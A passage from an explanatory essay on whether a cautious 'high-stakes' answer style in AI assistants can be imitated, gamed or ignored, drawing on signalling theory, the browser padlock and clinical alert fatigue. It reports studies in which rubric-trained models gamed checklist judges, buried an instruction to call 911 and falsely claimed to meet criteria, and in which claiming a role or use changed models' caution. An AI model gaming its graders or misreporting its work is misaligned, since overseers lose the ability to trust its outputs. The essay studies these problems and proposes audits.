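| Give reasons for and against, not only for | Palod and colleagues | 74.0% to 67.7% | 58.0% to 46.9% | Above 5.1 |
| Show source paragraphs, not an AI explanation | Irons and colleagues | 98% to 84% | 60% to 19% | Above about 3 |

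The thresholds are rough. Some of the differences behind them could be due to chance. The assistants in the experiments were wrong on 30% or 50% of the questions, and people may behave differently with one that is usually right. None of the experiments varied the stakes.

Even so, some designs in the table suit every answer, while others are worth reserving for serious questions. Links to accurate pages helped people whether the answer was right or wrong, so an assistant has no reason to save them for serious questions. Hedges and opposing reasons made people miss some right answers, so they are worth using only when a wrong answer would do several times as much harm as a right one would do good.

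The threshold for a hedge also depends heavily on the chance of error. If an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, a first-person hedge is worth using once *h* / *b* exceeds 0.8, which would include even answers about films. If the chance is 1%, *h* / *b* has to exceed 35. Like Rudner's argument, this favours a blunt warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin and a hedge on any reassurance.

Needless alarm is harder to include in the formula. Most people on warfarin who have a headache don't have a bleed in the brain, and some will be frightened to read about one. The rewritten answer limits the alarm by naming two signs, a blow to the head and a sudden, severe headache, so that someone with neither can tell the warning doesn't apply to them. A vaguer line such as "headaches can be serious for people on blood thinners" would worry readers without helping them decide whether to go to hospital.

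The longer answer is also 138 words, against 12 for the plain one, and takes about half a minute to read. Its first 12 words contain the same instruction, so a reader who stops there still knows what to do but not why. But someone skimming on a phone may miss the exception or the source. An assistant could leave out the numbers, the doubt about a single tablet and the exception, and give them if asked. That would leave the instruction, the signs of an emergency, the question about paracetamol and a place to check, in about 70 words.

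## How a high-stakes style could be imitated, gamed or ignored

The researchers wanted these designs to help readers decide well, but if a high-stakes style became familiar, other people would have reasons to imitate or avoid it. A fraudster might use it to make a fake investment look carefully vetted, and a user tired of warnings might describe a risky plan as harmless. Even if nobody abused the style, readers might stop noticing it.

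### When a signal is worth believing

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained why some signals carry information and others don't. In his example, an employer can't see how productive applicants are but can see how much education they have. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones only 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education then raises anyone's pay by 1. It costs the less productive applicants *y*, so they don't bother if *y* is above 1. It costs the more productive ones *y*/2, so they get it if *y* is below 2. When

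1 < *y* < 2

only the more productive applicants get the education, and the employer can tell the groups apart.

If education cost everyone 1 per unit, all the applicants would get the required amount, *y*, when it was below 1 and none would when it was above 1, so the employer would learn nothing. A signal therefore has to be harder to send for the people who would misuse it, not just hard for everyone. Sober prose takes almost no effort to write, whether the writer is honest or not.

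A message that takes no effort to send can still be informative if the sender has no reason to mislead. A friend who says "get that mole looked at" is worth believing because she gains nothing by lying. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. The sender reveals only the broad range in which the truth lies, and under certain assumptions the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar. Lecture notes from Columbia University describe words in a game of this kind as "purely conventions". They also describe a "babbling" outcome, in which listeners ignore the messages and speakers have no reason to make them informative.

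Reputation can also make a signal credible even when it is easy to send. Spence's applicants enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation. A company whose assistant answers the same person every day has a reputation to lose, unlike a scam website that disappears within a week.

Imitation could spoil a style that readers had learned to trust. Suppose careful assistants are wrong 2% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time, and at first only the careful ones write soberly. A reader would lose $100 by acting on a wrong answer, and checking an answer costs $5. Acting on a sober answer loses $2 on average, so the reader skips the check and saves an average of $3. Acting on any other answer loses $20 on average, so the reader checks.

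Scammers notice that readers don't check sober answers, so they start writing false answers in a sober style. Once scammers write 5% of all sober answers, 6.9% of sober answers are wrong. Readers who skip the check then lose $6.90 per answer on average to save $5. When readers realise this, they go back to checking everything, and the careful assistants' style no longer saves them anything.

If imitators who are always wrong write a share *x* of the sober answers, checking becomes worthwhile again when

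0.02(1 − *x*) + *x* > *c* / *L*

where *c* is the cost of a check and *L* the loss from a wrong answer. With $100 at stake, this happens once scammers write about 3% of the sober answers. With $200 at stake, it takes only about 0.5%. If the imitators are merely careless assistants, the figures are about 17% and 3%. A style that readers take as a sign of reliability is therefore easiest to spoil where the stakes are highest.

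A scammer would have no reason to copy a high-stakes style if readers took it to mean "check this before you act". Supporters of the style want it read that way, but readers could easily take a grave, expert manner as a sign of competence, since Fan and colleagues found that expert-like explanations sustain trust in wrong answers.

### Copying the style

There is good evidence that AI writing tools can weaken a signal in prose. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short jobs, after it gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with the tool sent letters that matched the job posts more closely. Once the tool was available, the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer immediately fell by 52%. The fall was larger among experienced employers, and employers began to rely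 more on applicants' work histories. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), an earlier study of the same website, also found that language models had disrupted a previously informative signal.

Employers on such a site read many letters and later see who did good work, so they can learn quickly that a letter means less than it did. Someone who asks an assistant about a lease may not discover for years that the answer was wrong, so they would probably go on trusting a copied style for longer than those employers would.

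No assistant has yet made a high-stakes style widely familiar, so whether scammers would copy one is still conjecture. The nearest precedent is an icon most people have seen thousands of times.

### The browser padlock

In the 1990s, web browsers began showing a padlock for sites that encrypted their connections with HTTPS. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) explains that the padlock meant nobody could eavesdrop on the connection or tamper with it, but the people running the site could still be dishonest.

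In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Only 11% thought the padlock meant a secure connection and nothing else. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections. The remaining 30% expected only other things, such as protection against phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to steal passwords and money.

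The same survey showed people an unfamiliar online shop. With the padlock icon in place, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% when the researchers removed it and left the rest of the shop unchanged. The padlock had no bearing on whether the shop would send the goods.

A site needs a certificate to use HTTPS, and certificates used to cost money. *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2021) describes how issuers such as Let's Encrypt later began issuing them automatically and for free, which made the web safer but also helped criminals. When the researchers posed as phishers and applied for certificates, the issuers failed to screen out suspicious domain names. The issuers also rarely cancelled certificates after the researchers reported abuse.

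Fewer than 3% of phishing sites used HTTPS in late 2016, but almost a quarter did a year later, according to Global Security Mag's *APWG research indicates that 25% of phishing sites are now abusing HTTPS*. By the second quarter of 2021 the share was 82%, according to the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2021* (2021) from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing. Of the certificates on those sites, 90% were of the simplest kind, which is mostly free and only requires an applicant to prove control of a domain name. Part of the rise reflects the spread of HTTPS across the whole web, but that spread is also why the padlock stopped distinguishing honest sites from dishonest ones, since both could get it for free.

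The phishers' padlock icons were accurate because their connections were encrypted. The icon misled people who thought it stood for something other than encryption. A "carefully checked" style could mislead in the same way if an assistant had checked the spelling of a drug's name but not the dose.

Google announced in May 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon that September. By then, more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used HTTPS, so a secure connection was normal and no longer needed marking. Chrome kept its warning for sites without HTTPS. This precedent is therefore a much stronger argument against a style that reassures readers than against one that warns them.

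Readers may also not notice when a familiar sign is missing. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an earlier study of simulated online banking in which every participant entered a password even though the researchers had removed the padlock and the "https" from the address. In their own survey, which asked people to judge a site's trustworthiness, only 26% of those who saw no icon mentioned its absence.

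### Selling an appearance of care

A company could give its assistant a grave, meticulous manner to make the product seem safe, without spending anything to make its answers more accurate. This is also conjecture, but the incentive is real. Many people in the padlock survey judged the shop by its appearance, and one thought it looked "professional enough to have adequate security".

Reputation gives a company some reason to hold back, but only if customers can trace a bad outcome to the assistant. They will probably notice if a charger it recommended doesn't fit, but they are much less likely to notice that a cautious-sounding answer left out a better treatment. The company's interests also only partly overlap with the user's, since both want the user to avoid disaster, but the company also wants the user to keep using the assistant.

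If buyers compared only the wording, a rival whose assistant is careful but plain would be at a disadvantage. The rival might then have to adopt the solemn manner too, and buyers would have no way to tell the products apart.

### Misstating the stakes

Users can easily misdescribe their situation, so an assistant can rely on what they say only as far as their goals match its own. The goals usually do match. Someone with a headache gains little by inventing a medical history, but someone who finds warnings annoying might falsely claim to be a doctor to avoid them.

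The role a user claims can change the answer. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) put the same mental-health cases to 41 models from the point of view of a patient, a caregiver or a clinician, and collected 35,055 answers. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but 66% of answers to clinicians. On questions about medication, they did so in 58% of answers to clinicians. Statements such as "I am not a doctor" appeared in 14% of answers to patients and caregivers and 6% of answers to clinicians.

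Much of this difference is sensible, because a psychiatrist doesn't need advice to see a psychiatrist. But the models couldn't verify the user's profession, so a patient who claimed to be a clinician would presumably get the same reduced caution.

Claiming expertise made little difference to how often models warned about everyday dangers such as mixing bleach and ammonia. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested included a safety caveat in 94.4% of answers to self-described physicians and 89.6% of answers to researchers, about as often as for anonymous users. The two results are compatible because a clinician may not need a referral but is just as vulnerable to the gas from bleach and ammonia.

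Users could also understate what depends on the answer. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were more willing to write text based on a false document when it was for private study notes than when it was for official use. Someone whose request for a hospital leaflet failed could therefore try again and call it study notes. The experiment shows that the stated use affects those two models, but how often people lie about it is unknown. Users could also exaggerate the stakes. Saying "my life depends on this" might produce a more careful answer about a recipe, which would do little harm beyond taking up the reader's time.

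Stating an answer's assumptions, such as "This dose is for adults without liver disease", also protects people who have misdescribed themselves, at least if they read the assumptions and want to be safe.

### Training for the look of caution

Developers may produce hollow caution by accident. In rubric-based training, an AI judge compares each answer with a checklist, and the model learns to write answers that score well. The usual reward is a weighted sum,

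reward = (sum of the weights of the items met) / (sum of all the weights)

with deductions for any items that describe mistakes. Suppose a checklist for a feverish baby has ten equally weighted items, and one is "tells the parent to get urgent care". An answer with that instruction and three other items scores 40%. An answer that leaves it out but includes seven easy reminders, such as offering fluids, scores 70%.

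*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that training can exploit this. After medical training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored higher on detailed checklists of the usual kind (32.1, up from 26.6) but lower on separate criteria that doctors wrote and the training didn't use (26.0, down from 54.1). The doctors' criteria included whether the answer stated an emergency referral clearly. The model's answers became four times as long, and in one, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

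The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what raised or lowered the judge's reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, a negligible drop given that rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point.

Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore the lost quality, so length wasn't the main cause. Changing how credit was added up helped more. The researchers grouped related items, gave the model credit for a group only if it met every item, and cancelled that credit under certain conditions, such as when an answer delayed urgent care. The score on the doctors' criteria then rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

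A stronger judge reduces gaming but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the checklist items for which a model had newly earned credit during medical training. With a weak judge, the share of these credits that three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even after training with the strong judge, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

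This is partly because most items rewarded answers for including something. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy the item "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider" by adding a stock disclaimer. The model may also learn to praise its own work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly claimed that its answers met the checklist when they lacked the required explanation, and the judge could still give them high scores.

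Researchers have shown that training can reward the look of thoroughness, at least in fairly small models with AI judges. It is reasonable to suspect that training also makes commercial assistants sound cautious without being careful, but this is still conjecture. *MedRedFlag* (2026) contains a hint of it. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed a patient's false assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less. The study doesn't show that training caused the problem. Methods other than training can also produce cautious words without useful caution. When researchers steered a small model's activations towards caution, it gave advice about buying a laptop.

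### When most alarms are false

Even an honest and well-designed marker will often appear on the wrong answers, because most questions aren't serious. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 questions are high-stakes, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the rest. It raises 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share *k* of questions is high-stakes, and the detector flags a fraction *s* of those and a fraction *f* of the others, then

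share of alarms that are right = *sk* / (*sk* + *f*(1 − *k*))

The table compares this detector with McKenzie and colleagues' probe, which caught 43% of high-stakes messages at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Setting | High-stakes questions per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | High-stakes questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, invented detector | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% | 2 |
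| Medical app, invented detector | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 20 |
| General assistant, probe | 20 | About 9 | About 10 | 47% | About 11 |

When the probe flags a question as serious, it is right much more often than the cruder detector, but it misses more than half of the serious questions. In a medical app, most of the cruder detector's flags can still be right because more of the users' questions are serious. A high-stakes style may therefore suit specialised products better than general ones.

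A flag can be worth acting on even if it is usually false. Suppose a wrong answer costs $2,000 on a high-stakes question and $20 on any other, with a 5% error rate and a $5 check as before. A flagged answer from the first detector then has an expected loss of about $16, so a reader who knew these figures would check every flagged answer. But readers may ignore the flags if they notice only that five in six are false.

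Doctors face a similar problem with software that warns them about drug interactions and allergies. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, because the alert didn't matter for that patient. But a doctor who overrides almost every alert may also override an important one, such as a warning about warfarin.

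A 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues found that primary-care clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them, especially as more of them were repeats. It found no evidence that responses to a newly introduced alert declined simply with time. If the same holds for assistants, a developer should limit how often one person sees the same warning. A patient who asks about warfarin every week may need the full explanation once and a single sentence afterwards.

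Clinical alerts are an imperfect comparison because they interrupt trained professionals many times a day, while a paragraph in a chat is easier to skip and its reader may know nothing about the danger. Nobody has measured how quickly people would tire of a high-stakes style in an assistant.

### Making the signal harder to fake

One remedy is to tie the signal to work that someone can check. By Spence's reasoning, this helps only if a false claim is harder to get through the check than a true one. An assistant can find a real NHS page that advises against taking ibuprofen with an anticoagulant. A scammer giving the opposite advice would have to invent a page or misquote a real one, which is harder to get away with if software opens the link and compares the text. Without such a check, invented references are easy to produce, and Li and Aral found that they raised trust about as much as valid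 ones.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of this kind. Its 81 participants rated three short academic summaries, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some summaries were true, and others were fluent inventions, such as an account of a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty". Each person saw one summary as plain text, one with a banner disclosing that AI had made it, and one beside a panel showing how many of its claims had passed verification.

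| What people saw | Average rating of false summaries | Average rating of true summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

People couldn't tell invention from fact by the text alone, but they could when the panel was shown, and the difference was very large (1.82 standard deviations). The researchers had set the panel by hand so that it was always correct, so the experiment shows that people will follow an accurate signal, but not whether anyone can supply one. The false summary shown with the panel was also always the one about matcha, so the topic may have affected its rating.

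Zhang and colleagues separately tested a working version of the score on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model judged false. A randomly chosen true answer outscored a randomly chosen false one only 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The score was higher for claims that web pages supported, and many pages support popular misconceptions. One component did somewhat better alone, at 60.1%. It lowered the score if the model gave contradictory answers when asked the same question five times, but it can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

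A panel driven by that score could do harm. If people reacted to a mistaken "5 of 5 claims verified" as they did to a correct one, they would rate a false summary at about 8, compared with about 6 for the text alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this but name it as a next step. They also list ways to game the score, such as imitating a trusted web domain. The calculation took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is too slow for ordinary chat but might be acceptable for a question about a drug.

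Another remedy is to let the app control the signal. If only the app can draw a warning panel, in a part of the screen that the model's text can't reach, a malicious web page that the assistant quotes can't produce a convincing copy. This does little against a scammer who builds a separate app or against the company that owns the panel, and it requires people to know which parts of the screen to trust. Some websites put pictures of padlocks in their own pages, and von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an argument that this trains people to ignore the real one. The browser's control over the real padlock also didn't help once phishers could qualify for it.

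Audits could catch companies and training methods that produce the style without the care. An auditor could adapt the method of *Curbside Chatbots*, which keeps the case the same and changes only who is asking. The auditor would keep the question the same, change what depends on the answer, and count how often the high-stakes style appears. This would reveal missed cases and false alarms. Repeating the test with false claims about the user's role would show how easily people can switch the style off.

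The auditor would also have to judge whether the marked answers are better, for example whether they give the urgent instruction first and are wrong less often. The developer's own checklist isn't enough for this. The model that buried the instruction to call 911 had improved according to its developer's checklist, and only criteria from outside its training showed that its answers had become worse.
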